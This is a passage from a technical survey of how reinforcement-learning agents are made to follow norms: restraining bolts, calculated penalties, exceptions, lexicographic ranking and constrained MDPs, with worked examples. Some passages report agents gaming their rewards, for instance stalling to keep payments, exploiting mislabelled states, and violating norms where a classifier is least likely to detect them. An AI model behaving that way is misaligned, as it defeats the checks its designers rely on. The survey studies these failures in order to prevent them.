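| 50 | 401.0 | **435.9** | 386.8 |
| 80 | 596.4 | 611.6 | **625.0** |
| 110 | 791.8 | 787.3 | **863.2** |

The merchant does best by cutting the tree when r is below about 73.6, and by stalling when r is higher. Neufeld and colleagues also saw stalling in their experiments, where agents got stuck in cycles.

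The example assumes that the merchant loses one payment for cutting the tree and that the payments then resume. Taken literally, however, an "always" formula stays false for the rest of the episode once the merchant has broken it. The merchant would then lose all six remaining payments, and any reward between 22.0 and 59.99 would make it comply. If the merchant could stall forever instead of for 15 steps, the upper limit would drop to 21.6, below the lower limit, and no such range would exist. A merchant that had already lost all its future payments would also have no reason to spare the next tree.

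In De Giacomo and colleagues' framework, a formula can also include a label for the end of the episode, so that the bolt gives its reward only once, at the end. This removes the incentive to stall. But a single reward can't distinguish one violation from ten, and the agent has to work out much later which of its actions lost it the reward.

### Punishing violations instead

Neufeld and colleagues' solution, the normative restraining bolt, subtracts a penalty when a formula describing a violation becomes true. It follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations as rules whose violation necessarily leads to a sanction. A merchant that is nowhere near a tree now receives nothing from the bolt, so it can't gain from waiting.

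In the example above, all the payments for compliance drop out. At γ = 0.9, complying is worth 75.4 points, stalling is worth −10.3, and cutting the tree is worth 143.0 − 0.656r, where r is now the penalty. Complying is always better than stalling, and it is better than cutting the tree if r is above 103.14. The penalty no longer has an upper bound.

An agent can also stall because it has no other way to comply with its norms. In a later experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, the merchant had to cross a dangerous area to reach the market, but its only norm was to avoid such areas. It circled near its home until the episode timed out. It set off once the researchers added the sunset deadline and gave the deadline priority, using an "ordered" bolt that calculates penalties from a ranking of the norms.

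Normative restraining bolts can handle three kinds of obligation. Here B is the condition that triggers the norm, A is what the norm requires, and D is the deadline:

| Obligation | Example | Violation formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: do A whenever B holds | At a tree, do not extract wood | eventually (B and not A) |
| Maintenance: after B, keep A true until D | After entering a school zone, stay below 30 km/h until the zone ends | eventually (B and (not D until not A)) |
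| Achievement: after B, make A true before D | After leaving home, reach the market before sunset | eventually (B and (not A until D)) |

The formulas can refer to actions as well as states, which the original bolt did not allow. The rule about wood needs this because a merchant at a tree is in the same state whether it is about to extract wood or walk past. Each norm also has its own formula and penalty, so a duty that arises only after a violation, such as the merchant's duty to negotiate when attacked, can carry a separate penalty.

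### Counting repeated violations

Once an "eventually" formula becomes true, it stays true, so after one violation the bolt would subtract the penalty on every remaining step, whatever the agent did. A merchant forced through one dangerous area would then gain nothing by avoiding the next.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state. A merchant that misses the sunset deadline is penalized once, and one that cuts three trees is penalized three times. For maintenance obligations, the automaton returns to its state from just before the violation, because the duty is still in force. A car that speeds for ten steps in the school zone receives ten penalties. The total therefore depends on the step length the designer chooses, and halving it doubles the number of penalties for the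 same stretch of speeding.

The reset rule for maintenance obligations can also miss continuing violations. Suppose the label "entering the zone" is true for only one step, and the car is already speeding on that step. The bolt subtracts one penalty and the automaton returns to the state before the duty began, so the car can keep speeding without further penalties. A trigger that stays true, such as "in the zone", avoids this.

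Resetting also shrinks the state space, because no automaton remains in its "violated" state. The automaton for the sunset norm then has only two reachable states, and an automaton for an immediate norm has only one, so it doesn't enlarge the state space. Ten deadlines like the merchant's multiply the number of states by at most 1,024, compared with 59,049 without the reset.

### Exceptions as cancelling rewards

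To allow an exception, the designer adds a formula with a positive reward that cancels the penalty. The "environmentally friendly" merchant may extract wood only if it has none:

eventually (at a tree and extract): −100

eventually (at a tree and extract and has no wood): +100

If the merchant has no wood when it extracts some, both formulas become true on the same step and their rewards add up to zero. If it already has wood, only the penalty applies. In Neufeld and colleagues' experiment, the trained merchant extracted wood exactly once.

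This works because the exception contains every condition of the violation and adds one more. If the designer left out "at a tree" and wrote the exception as "eventually (extract and has no wood)", a merchant without wood that extracted ore from a rock would receive 100 points with no penalty to cancel, so the exception would reward mining. To prevent this, the exception's condition must logically imply the violation's condition, so that the bolt never gives the reward without also subtracting the penalty.

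Other mistakes can create a bonus even when this condition holds. If the designer adds another exception for extracting wood in winter, a merchant without wood in winter meets both exceptions and receives 200 points against a penalty of 100. The designer has to write exceptions that can't apply together. The reward and penalty must also be equal and arrive at the same time. At γ = 0.9, a cancelling reward of 100 that arrives one step late is worth only 90, so the agent still loses 10 points for doing something permitted.

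An agent may also fail to use a permission. In Neufeld and colleagues' "vegetarian" version of Pac-Man, an exception lets the agent eat blue ghosts but not orange ones. An agent trained with a neural-network version of Q-learning ate 1.90 blue ghosts and 0.05 orange ghosts per game. An agent trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, ate 0.73 blue ghosts and 0.02 orange ones and scored about 250 points less, probably because it had more difficulty telling the ghosts apart.

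Designers also have to think of every exception in advance. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) proposes connecting norms to the human values behind them and permitting a violation when those values justify it.

### When the labels are wrong

A labelling function can miss violations, and it can also report ones that didn't happen, so that the agent is wrongly penalised. Neufeld and colleagues expect both kinds of error to slow learning and lead to worse policies.

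False alarms weaken a penalty much as missed violations do. Suppose the bolt imposes a penalty of size r, detects a real violation with probability p, and wrongly reports one with probability q when the agent complies. Leaving delay aside, the expected penalty is p·r for violating and q·r for complying, so the agent violates whenever its gain g is greater than (p − q)·r. With a gain of 10 and p = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 11.1 if there are no false alarms, and 16.7 if q is 0.3. If q is as high as p, no penalty can deter the agent.

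With deadlines, a single wrong label can have a lasting effect. If the labelling function misses the merchant's visit to the market, the duty stays pending and the merchant is penalised at sunset despite having complied. If it labels a clearing in the forest as the market, the automaton cancels the duty and the merchant can skip the market without penalty. An agent can learn to exploit such a mistake if it happens reliably. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) found this in agents trained with reward machines, which are automata that output rewards. Agents that simply trusted an imperfect model of the labels exploited its errors, failing tasks and behaving unsafely.

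The paper addresses this by estimating which state the automaton is in, instead of accepting each label as true or false. A merchant that has probably visited the market would then count as having probably fulfilled its duty. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) reports that algorithms designed for uncertain labels collected more reward and needed less training data. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also bases rewards on probabilities over the automaton's states.

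Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, took another approach, using the original kind of restraining bolt. Image classifiers supplied the labels, and the bolt gave a smaller reward when a classifier's confidence was between 50% and 90%. In one test, an agent on a 6-by-6 grid had to visit either the top-right or the bottom-left corner once on the way to its goal. Both corners carried the same full reward, but the classifier for the bottom-left corner was never more than 87% confident. The agent learned to use the top-right corner, where the bolt could confirm its compliance. When the bolt penalizes violations instead, uncertain labels encourage the agent to break the norm where the classifier is least likely to detect it, because it loses least there.

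## Can the right size of penalty be calculated?

When the merchant had only three options, to comply, cut the tree or stall, a few lines of arithmetic gave the smallest penalty that worked, 103.14. But even a small environment has far too many policies to list. With four actions and 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ ways to assign an action to each state, a number with 61 digits. To calculate a penalty, a program has to find the few policies that can affect the answer.

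### One value for each norm

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives the task and each norm its own reward function, so a policy has a separate value for each. V₀ is its expected return from the task, and V₁ is minus the expected number of violations of the first norm, with later violations counting for less. A weighted sum combines them:

V₀ + r₁V₁ + r₂V₂ + …

Neufeld and colleagues rewrote the normative restraining bolt in this form. A weight of 50 on a norm has the same effect as a penalty of 50 in the reward, so the best policy stays the same. But a policy's separate values don't depend on the weights, so a designer can describe each policy by those values once and then work out which weights make it the best.

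### The smallest weight that works

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar solved this problem for an agent with one ethical objective besides its task. They call the step "ethical embedding" because it builds the ethical objective into the reward the agent learns from.

In their example, an agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking its path. It gains 20 points for reaching the destination and loses 1 for each step before that. The ethical objective subtracts 10 points if the agent throws the garbage at another agent, and adds 10 if it pushes the garbage into a bin. The deduction enforces a norm, while the bonus rewards praiseworthy behaviour that isn't required by any norm. A single weight w multiplies both the deduction and the bonus.

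| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 4.67 − 10w | w is below 0.24 |
| Clear the path without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 | w is between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.59 + 2.4w | w is above 0.7 |

The bonus for using the bin is worth only 2.4 at the start because the agent earns it several steps later.

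These three policies make up the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one weight. Each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against w, and the hull consists of the lines that are highest at some point. The program can ignore every other policy. Suppose a compromise policy had a task value of 1.4 and an ethical value of 1. At w = 0.7 its sum would be 2.1, while two of the policies in the table reach 2.27, and its sum would be below the highest at every other weight too. No weight can make an agent choose this compromise, even if it is exactly what the designer wants. All methods that use weighted sums have this limit, including penalties.

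To enforce the norm alone, w has to exceed 0.24. At 0.24, the penalty for hitting the other agent is 2.4 points, which equals what the agent gains by throwing the garbage (4.67 − 2.27), as the break-even condition predicts. To make the agent use the bin as well, w has to exceed 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set it to 0.71, and an agent trained with Q-learning took the garbage to the bin.

They also proved that a large enough weight always exists, provided that some policy is fully ethical. Any policy that isn't fully ethical has a lower ethical value, so raising the weight eventually makes its total value lower than the ethical policy's. There are finitely many policies that assign one action to each state, so some weight is large enough to do this for all the unethical ones. Every larger weight works too.

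However, the smallest weight leaves little room for error. At a weight of 0.71, using the bin is worth 2.29 and only clearing the path is worth 2.27, so an agent whose estimates are wrong by 1% could prefer the wrong policy. At a weight of 2, the values are 5.39 and 2.27, and the best policy does not change. For a single ethical objective, the calculated weight is therefore more useful as a lower bound than as the weight to use.

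### Finding the hull

The standard algorithm for finding the hull is convex hull value iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan introduced in 2008. It extends value iteration, which recomputes the best value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it until the values stop changing much. Convex hull value iteration keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of one number. In each round, it discounts the vectors of the next states, averages them by how likely each next state is, and adds the current rewards. It then pools the results for all actions and keeps only the vectors that are best for some weight.

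These sets can become very large, and in the worst case the hull contains as many policies as there are ways to assign actions to states. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which Q-learning does not. A designer who can run the algorithm therefore already has a full model of the environment, and the resulting hull contains the values of the policy that the agent will later be trained to find.

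### Ranking norms and solving for the penalties

With several norms, there may be no policy that is best on all of them. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to several moral values. Neufeld and colleagues adapted that work to norms with deadlines and exceptions. In their "ordered normative restraining bolt", the designer supplies a violation formula for each norm and a ranking of the norms, but no penalties. A program then works out the penalties in four steps:

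1. It adds the norms' automata to the environment, as for an ordinary bolt.
2. It computes the part of the convex hull in which every penalty is positive and the task has a weight of 1.
3. It picks out the policy that follows the ranking. This policy has the fewest violations of the top norm. Among policies that tie on that norm, it has the fewest violations of the next one, and so on down to the task.
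4. It finds the smallest penalties that make this policy better than every other policy on the hull.

The last step is a linear program, which minimises a sum subject to linear inequalities:

minimise r₁ + r₂ + …

subject to (weighted sum of the chosen policy) ≥ (weighted sum of any other policy on the hull) + ε

The small positive number ε ensures that the chosen policy scores strictly higher than the alternatives. The designer then trains the agent by ordinary Q-learning with the resulting penalties.

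A simplified version of the merchant's problem shows what the program does. The merchant's first priority is to reach the market before sunset, and its second is to avoid dangerous areas. Ignoring discounting, suppose it has three options:

| Option | Task return | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 0 | 1 | 0 | −r₁ |
| Careful route | 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 − r₂ |
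| Profitable route | 50 | 0 | 2 | 50 − 2r₂ |

Both routes meet the deadline, but the careful one enters fewer dangerous areas, so it comes first in the ranking. It beats the profitable route if r₂, the penalty for entering a dangerous area, is above 30, and it beats staying at home if r₁, the penalty for missing the deadline, is greater than r₂ − 20. The smallest penalties that make the careful route best are therefore just above 30 for r₂ and just above 10 for r₁.

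The deadline norm is more important but has the smaller penalty, because the task reward already draws the merchant to the market and the penalty only has to supply the rest of the incentive. Increasing one penalty "to be safe" can also reverse the merchant's choice. If the designer raises the danger penalty to 100 and leaves the deadline penalty at 10, the careful route is worth −80 and staying at home is worth −10, so the merchant stays at home.

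The penalties for the actual merchant follow the same pattern. Neufeld and colleagues obtained penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these values, the trained merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, stayed out of the second and reached the market on time.

In another test, the merchant could move only towards the market and was required to hand over its goods if attacked. The calculated penalty was only 2.9 for entering a dangerous area but 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods. The first penalty was probably low because a merchant that gives up its goods has less to gain from a dangerous route. A calculated penalty depends on what the agent could gain in a particular environment under a particular set of norms, so it is a poor measure of how serious the violation is.

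The main drawback is the time and memory the calculation needs. Finding the two penalties for the deadline and the dangerous areas took about two and a half hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory, on a map small enough for the agent to keep its Q-values in a table. The designer has to do this only once, before training, but Neufeld and colleagues judged the method infeasible for Pac-Man. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, measured how the computation needed for such guarantees changes as the number of values increases. They treat the agent's own task as a value, "achievement", which is ranked with safety and comfort, and the agent's behaviour depends on the order of the three.

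### What the guarantee covers

Neufeld and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties follows the ranking. The theorem doesn't limit violations during training, and it doesn't apply to an agent whose policy is suboptimal because it stopped learning too early or its neural network estimates some values badly. Since the penalties are the smallest that work, a noncompliant policy may earn almost as much reward after penalties as the compliant one, so these errors are more likely to cause violations.

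The theorem also guarantees only the lowest discounted count of violations that the ranking allows, which may not be zero. Because later violations count for less, the policy with the lowest discounted count may not have the fewest violations. At γ = 0.9, two violations ten steps from now count as 0.70 and one violation now counts as 1, so if those were the only options, the policy would choose the two later violations.

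The full linear program compares policies from every state. If an environment has one starting state, as the merchant's does, the designer can make the program smaller by comparing policies from that state alone. This leaves another gap, because the result covers only journeys that begin there, not what the merchant would do if someone placed it elsewhere on the map.

### Ranking the values directly

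A designer can also avoid penalties of a particular size by having the agent apply the ranking itself. Neufeld does this in norm-guided reinforcement learning, where a theorem prover checks each action against the norms and the agent receives a fixed negative reward for a violation. To choose an action from its separate norm and task values, the agent uses a procedure called thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. Suppose Pac-Man has three options:

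| Action | Norm value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Go north | −0.4 | 120 |
| Go east | −0.1 | 30 |
| Stop | −0.1 | 25 |

The agent first keeps the actions with the highest norm value, east and stop. It then goes east, which has the higher task value of the two. It ignores the 120 points to the north because it has already ruled that action out. Neufeld later described the same procedure for more objectives, in which the agent considers them in order of rank and narrows its options at each one.

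If the penalty for each violation is 1,000 points instead of 1, the norm values become −400, −100 and −100, and the agent still goes east. Neufeld proves the general result that the size of the penalty makes no difference. Changing the penalty from q to p multiplies every policy's norm value by the same positive number, p/q, so the policies stay in the same order, with the same ones at the top.

This proof doesn't remove the problem for weighted sums. In a weighted sum, multiplying the penalty by ten has the same effect as multiplying the weight by ten, so the designer still has to choose one of them. The proof also doesn't hold for every threshold. The "threshold" in the procedure's name is a level above which the agent ignores differences in an objective. Neufeld sets it to 0 for the norms, and norm values are never above 0, so the agent takes every difference into account. With a threshold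 of −0.5, all three actions in the table would be good enough, and Pac-Man would go north. If the penalty were 1,000 at that same threshold, none of the actions would be good enough, and Pac-Man would go east again.

Ranking also avoids computing the hull, and the agent doesn't need a model of the environment. But in this simple form, the method treats all violations as equally serious, so it fails on contrary-to-duty obligations.

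### The car that never leaves the garage

Strict ranking has a more basic problem, which Neufeld and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk of a collision, the car never leaves the garage, even when a lower-ranked norm requires it to collect a child from school.

A large enough penalty also keeps a car parked, but how large depends on the collision risk. If a trip is worth 100 points and carries a collision risk of 0.001, any penalty above 100,000 is enough. Better brakes would lower the risk and so raise that threshold. Under strict ranking, the car stays parked however good its brakes are, because even at a risk of one in a billion, staying parked has the better norm value and the task reward never affects the choice.

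Calculating the penalties doesn't help, because ordered hard constraints enforce the same ranking. If the designer ranks avoiding collisions first, the linear program will return a penalty just above 100,000, and the theorem will guarantee that the optimal car stays in the garage. The merchant was less exposed to this problem because Neufeld and colleagues made its escape attempts always fail, which removed one source of chance.

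Something similar did happen in Pac-Man. Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reports that when Neufeld combined strict ranking with approximate Q-values, which larger mazes require, the agent stayed at its starting position because every other action risked breaking the norms. Approximation can also cause this problem when two actions are equally safe. Their estimated norm values are rarely identical, so a meaningless difference decides between them and the task has no influence.

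Schiehl tried a softer version developed by Skalse and colleagues. The agent treats all actions within a tolerance τ of the best norm value as equally good, then compares their task values. In a simplified Pac-Man game, the agents won most of their games while complying with the norms, but they did less well in a more complex maze. With a fixed τ, the size of the penalty matters again, because the tolerance has to suit it. The agent can also use the tolerance at every step, so over a long run the total loss in norm value can reach τ/(1 − γ), which is 100 times the tolerance at γ = 0.99.

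### Scoring the outcome

Neufeld and colleagues take another approach for environments that are too large for the hull. A search program proposes a set of penalties, trains agents with them, and observes how often they violate each norm and how well they play. It then gives the results a single score, ζ, and uses the scores so far to decide which penalties to try next. The score is

ζ = (average game score ÷ highest possible score) + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (1 − average violations of norm i ÷ most possible violations of norm i)

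Here w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The designer chooses b. If b is large enough, ζ orders policies exactly as a strict ranking would. With b = 1, every norm counts as much as the game score. With values in between, a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one.

Two of their trained agents show the effect. Both had to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points (the "hungry" norm) and avoid eating orange ghosts (the "vegetarian" norm), with the hungry norm ranked higher. An agent can violate the hungry norm at most once per game and the vegetarian norm at most twice, and the highest possible score is 1,795.

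| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry violations per game | 0.048 | 0.078 |
| Vegetarian violations per game | 0.400 | 0.052 |
| Average game score | 1,194 | 1,182 |
| ζ with b = 3 | 11.63 | **11.88** |
| ζ with b = 10 | **103.84** | 102.64 |

Agent A comes first under a strict ranking because it breaks the hungry norm slightly less often, although it eats nearly eight times as many orange ghosts. When b is below about 5.9, agent B comes first. Neufeld and colleagues saw the same trade-off across their search results. Raising b brought mostly marginal gains on the hungry norm but made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse. A designer can rescore the trained agents with a different b without retraining them, and so compare the available trade-offs before choosing one.

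Under the softened ranking, driving can score higher than parking. If a completed trip has a score of 1 and there can be at most one collision per trip, driving scores about 1 + 0.999b and parking scores b, so driving scores higher if b is below 1,000. But at b = 10, the value that Neufeld and colleagues used for Pac-Man, driving would score higher at any collision risk below about 10%, and no one would accept a risk near that level from a car. The designer still has to decide how much risk a trip is worth, and a value of b that suits one set of norms may allow too much risk under another.

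A result such as "0.05 violations per game and 1,182 points" is at least easier to judge than a penalty of 1,637. But a search has no proven guarantee of finding the best penalty and may miss better ones. It also can't find a policy outside the convex hull, because every agent it tests still maximises a weighted sum, and it needs far more computation than a single training run. Neufeld and colleagues expect that larger sets of norms would need only modestly more trials, but they have not yet tested this.

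### Switching a norm off

An agent that learns from a single combined reward has to learn again when a norm changes, because the penalties are mixed into its Q-values. Separate Q-values avoid this. In an ordered bolt, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q₀ + f₁r₁Q₁ + f₂r₂Q₂ + …

where Q₀ is the task value and each f is 1 while its norm is in force and 0 while it is suspended.

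Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a merchant that was forbidden to extract wood, at a penalty of 88.1. An exception allowed it to extract wood after 15 steps if it had none. The merchant passed the first tree, extracted wood from the second once the exception applied, and then left the other trees alone.

Suspending one norm can change the penalties needed for the others. In the simplified example with three options, the danger penalty had to be above 30. If the designer suspends the deadline, staying at home is the best option under the ranking, and a danger penalty just above 25 is enough. The designer may have to solve the linear program again, but does not have to repeat the computationally demanding step of computing the hull.

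After the ban on wood ends, the agent may still miss some of the wood it could collect if it learned its task values while obeying the ban. It will extract wood from a tree it happens to reach, because that action has a high task value of its own. But it may not make a detour to a distant tree, because it learned the values of the steps leading there on journeys where it took no wood. Further training would correct this. A completely new norm needs more work, because the agent has no Q-values for it and the designer has to compute a new hull that includes it.

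## What changes when violations have a limit instead of a price?

With a penalty, fixed or calculated, the designer controls violations only indirectly, through the reward the agent loses for each one. It is often easier to say how many violations are acceptable. A constrained MDP, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, uses that number as the limit d on expected violations.

Suppose a delivery car makes the same trip every day and can take one of two routes. Route A earns 10 points but includes one violation, such as driving down a street closed to traffic. Route B earns 4 points and includes none. The designer allows 0.25 violations per trip. If the car takes route A with probability q, then per trip it expects:

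return: 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

violations: q

The return grows with q, so the car does best by using its whole allowance. It takes route A a quarter of the time and earns 5.5 points on average.

This best policy is random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains several of Altman's results, including that the best policy may have to randomise but never has to remember the past, and that with n limits there is always a best policy that randomises in at most n states. Szepesvári also points out that randomising is hard to justify where people expect accountability. One example is a car that draws lots each morning to decide whether to break the law. But if the car must take the same route every day, it can only take B and earn 4. In large environments, even finding out whether any non-random policy meets the limits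 can be intractable.

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy. Its variables are how often the agent takes each action in each state. The return and the number of violations are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the limit adds one linear inequality. Most methods for agents that must learn without these probabilities use a Lagrange multiplier instead.

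### An automatic penalty

The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective by charging λ points for each expected violation above it:

L = (expected return) − λ × (expected violations − d)

To see why this helps, suppose an opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If a policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can lower L indefinitely by raising λ. Otherwise, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves just the return. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

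For any fixed λ, the part λ × d is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. The rest is the return minus λ per violation, so the multiplier is simply a penalty. For the delivery car,

L = 4 + 6q − λ(q − 0.25) = 4 + 0.25λ + (6 − λ)q

The car always takes route A if λ is below 6 and always takes route B if λ is above 6. At exactly 6, the last term disappears and every q gives 5.5, so the car has no reason to choose the right mixture over any other.

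The training program adjusts λ as it goes. The agent learns for a while with the current penalty, and the program then measures the average number of violations and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average violations − d))

The multiplier rises while violations exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as "a learned price of constraint violation".

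The table shows the loop for the delivery car with η = 5, assuming the car learns the best route for the current multiplier in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Route | Violations minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.75 | A | +0.75 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | B | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 6.25 | B | −0.25 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | A | +0.75 | 8.75 |
| 6 | 8.75 | B | −0.25 | 7.5 |
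| 7 | 7.5 | B | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 6.25 | B | −0.25 | 5 |

Rounds 5 to 8 then repeat.

Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit can stay the same when the task reward changes. If route A becomes worth 20 points, the designer only has to continue training, and the multiplier rises to around 16.

With a limit of zero, the multiplier can never fall, because there can't be fewer than zero violations. For the delivery car, it rises past 6 and stays there, so the loop automatically finds a sufficient penalty. But if every trip carries some risk of a violation, the multiplier keeps rising until the car stays in the garage, as it does under a strict ranking.

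### When to stop training

Over rounds 5 to 8, the car averages 0.25 violations and 5.5 points, exactly as it should, but it doesn't have the right policy in any single round. If the designer stops training after round 5, the car always takes route A and commits four times the permitted number of violations. If the designer stops after round 6, it always takes route B.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose multipliers keep changing meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the best possible return, although its policy at any one moment may be far from the best. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. Depending on the multipliers, the agent either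 returns to the middle region every second step or stays in one of the outer regions forever. The only multipliers that permit the right behaviour also make every other behaviour equally good.

Their solution is to keep updating the multiplier, λ, after training. The agent treats λ as part of its state and learns what to do at each value, so the multiplier can then track how far the agent is from its limit. The delivery car would take route A once, which raises the multiplier by 3.75, and then take route B for three lawful trips, which would bring it back down. This method doesn't require random choices, but someone has to keep counting the car's violations after training.

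Another solution is to save the policies from all the rounds and pick one at random for each trip. This gives the right average, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store a long sequence of neural networks. Szepesvári suggests adjusting the policy in small steps while the multiplier changes much faster. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy then settled on the right mixture. When the multiplier changed more slowly than the policy, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Nearly all the papers Szepesvári had seen that use two speeds make the multiplier the slower of the two.

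### Can a reward express a limit?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Constrained MDPs look like a counterexample, and researchers disagree about how serious a problem they are for the hypothesis.

A theorem in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) seems to favour the hypothesis. For a general class of policies, the highest return within the limit equals the lowest value of L the opponent can force by choosing λ. In the delivery example, the car's best choice is route A when λ is below 6, which gives an L of 10 − 0.75λ, and route B when λ is above 6, which gives 4 + 0.25λ. The opponent therefore does best at λ = 6, where both routes give 5.5, which is also the best return within the limit. The paper concludes that limits and weighted rewards trace the same set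 of best trade-offs, but that this doesn't always make the problem solvable.

Szepesvári calls the idea that the right multiplier can replace the limit a "scalarization fallacy". The two problems have the same best value, but the weighted one also has other solutions. At a penalty of 6, always taking route A also scores 5.5. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who chooses at random, but a player who always chooses rock will lose once the opponent adapts.

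Even the equality of values can fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie within a range and must prepare for the worst case. In this example, the two values differ unless the range shrinks to a single point.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, make a stronger claim. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one and the reward must also compare the others. A limit ranks every policy that meets it above every policy that doesn't. Policies that meet the limit are ranked by return, and the rest by how close they come to meeting it. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward based on the current state and action produces this order, except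 in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the limit.

No fixed reward can produce the right ranking of the delivery car's policies. They improve as q rises from 0 to 0.25, and every policy with a higher q is worse than the policy with q = 0. A fixed reward gives some value a for route A and b for route B, so a policy scores b + (a − b)q. This score is a straight line in q, so it can't rise until 0.25 and then fall.

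Skalse and Abate grant that if a reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, it can do so for any non-random policy that depends only on the current state. The car's best policy is random, so a fixed reward can at most make it tie with other policies. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise concludes that a reward that stays the same over time cannot express a wider class of goals that includes constrained MDPs.

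However, researchers can change what the state includes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent once that cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the delivery car's state records the violations in each block of four trips, and a second violation in the same block carries a 100-point penalty. The car's best policy is then to take route A once and route B three times, for 22 points per block, or 5.5 per trip. An ordinary reward produces this behaviour without any random choice.

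The disagreement is therefore largely about what the reward is allowed to depend on. Bowling, Martin and colleagues take a similar view of the wider debate in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. In practice, a designer can't replace a limit with a penalty that depends only on the current step, but can sometimes replace it with one that depends on a running count. The count also makes the norm stricter, because the original limit allows two violations in a row as long as the average stays within it, while the penalty discourages a second violation in every block.

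### What an average hides

A limit on the average allows a few very bad trips if the others are good enough. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a simulated task in which a car drives to a goal past hazards. The table gives the agents' safety costs during training.

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in the worst 10% of episodes | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 2.96 |
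| Lagrange multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 2.91 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 16.8 | 53 | 2.91 |
| Sauté RL | 0.2 | 0 | 2.81 |

The two methods that limit the average cost lowered it a little but hardly changed the worst episodes. Sauté RL, the paper's own method, tracks the remaining budget in the state and is designed to meet the limit in almost every episode. It nearly eliminated the cost but had a slightly lower task score. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) explains that Sauté RL's reward is minus infinity once the budget runs out. That paper uses a bounded adjustment to the reward instead, because its method is meant to control long-run averages.

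An average also depends on where the agent starts. Suppose half of the delivery car's trips begin at a depot from which every route is lawful. The limit of 0.25 per trip then allows the car to take route A on half of its other trips. If three quarters of the trips begin at the depot, the car can break the norm on every remaining trip, even though nothing about the closed street has changed. Szepesvári shows more generally that a constrained MDP may have no single policy that is best for every mix of starting states. This averaging makes sense for a resource such as fuel, but it is harder to defend for a norm that protects the people who live on the closed street.

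### Exceeding the limit during training

The update rule reacts only after violations have exceeded the limit. It also adds up past excesses, so the multiplier can still be rising when the agent has nearly corrected its behaviour, and can stay high long afterwards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, identified the resulting swings as a cause of violations during training. They added two terms to the update, one for the current excess and one for how fast it is changing. The same remedy made no significant difference in the experiments for *Saute RL*, even after much tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the agent alternating between breaking its limits and being too cautious.

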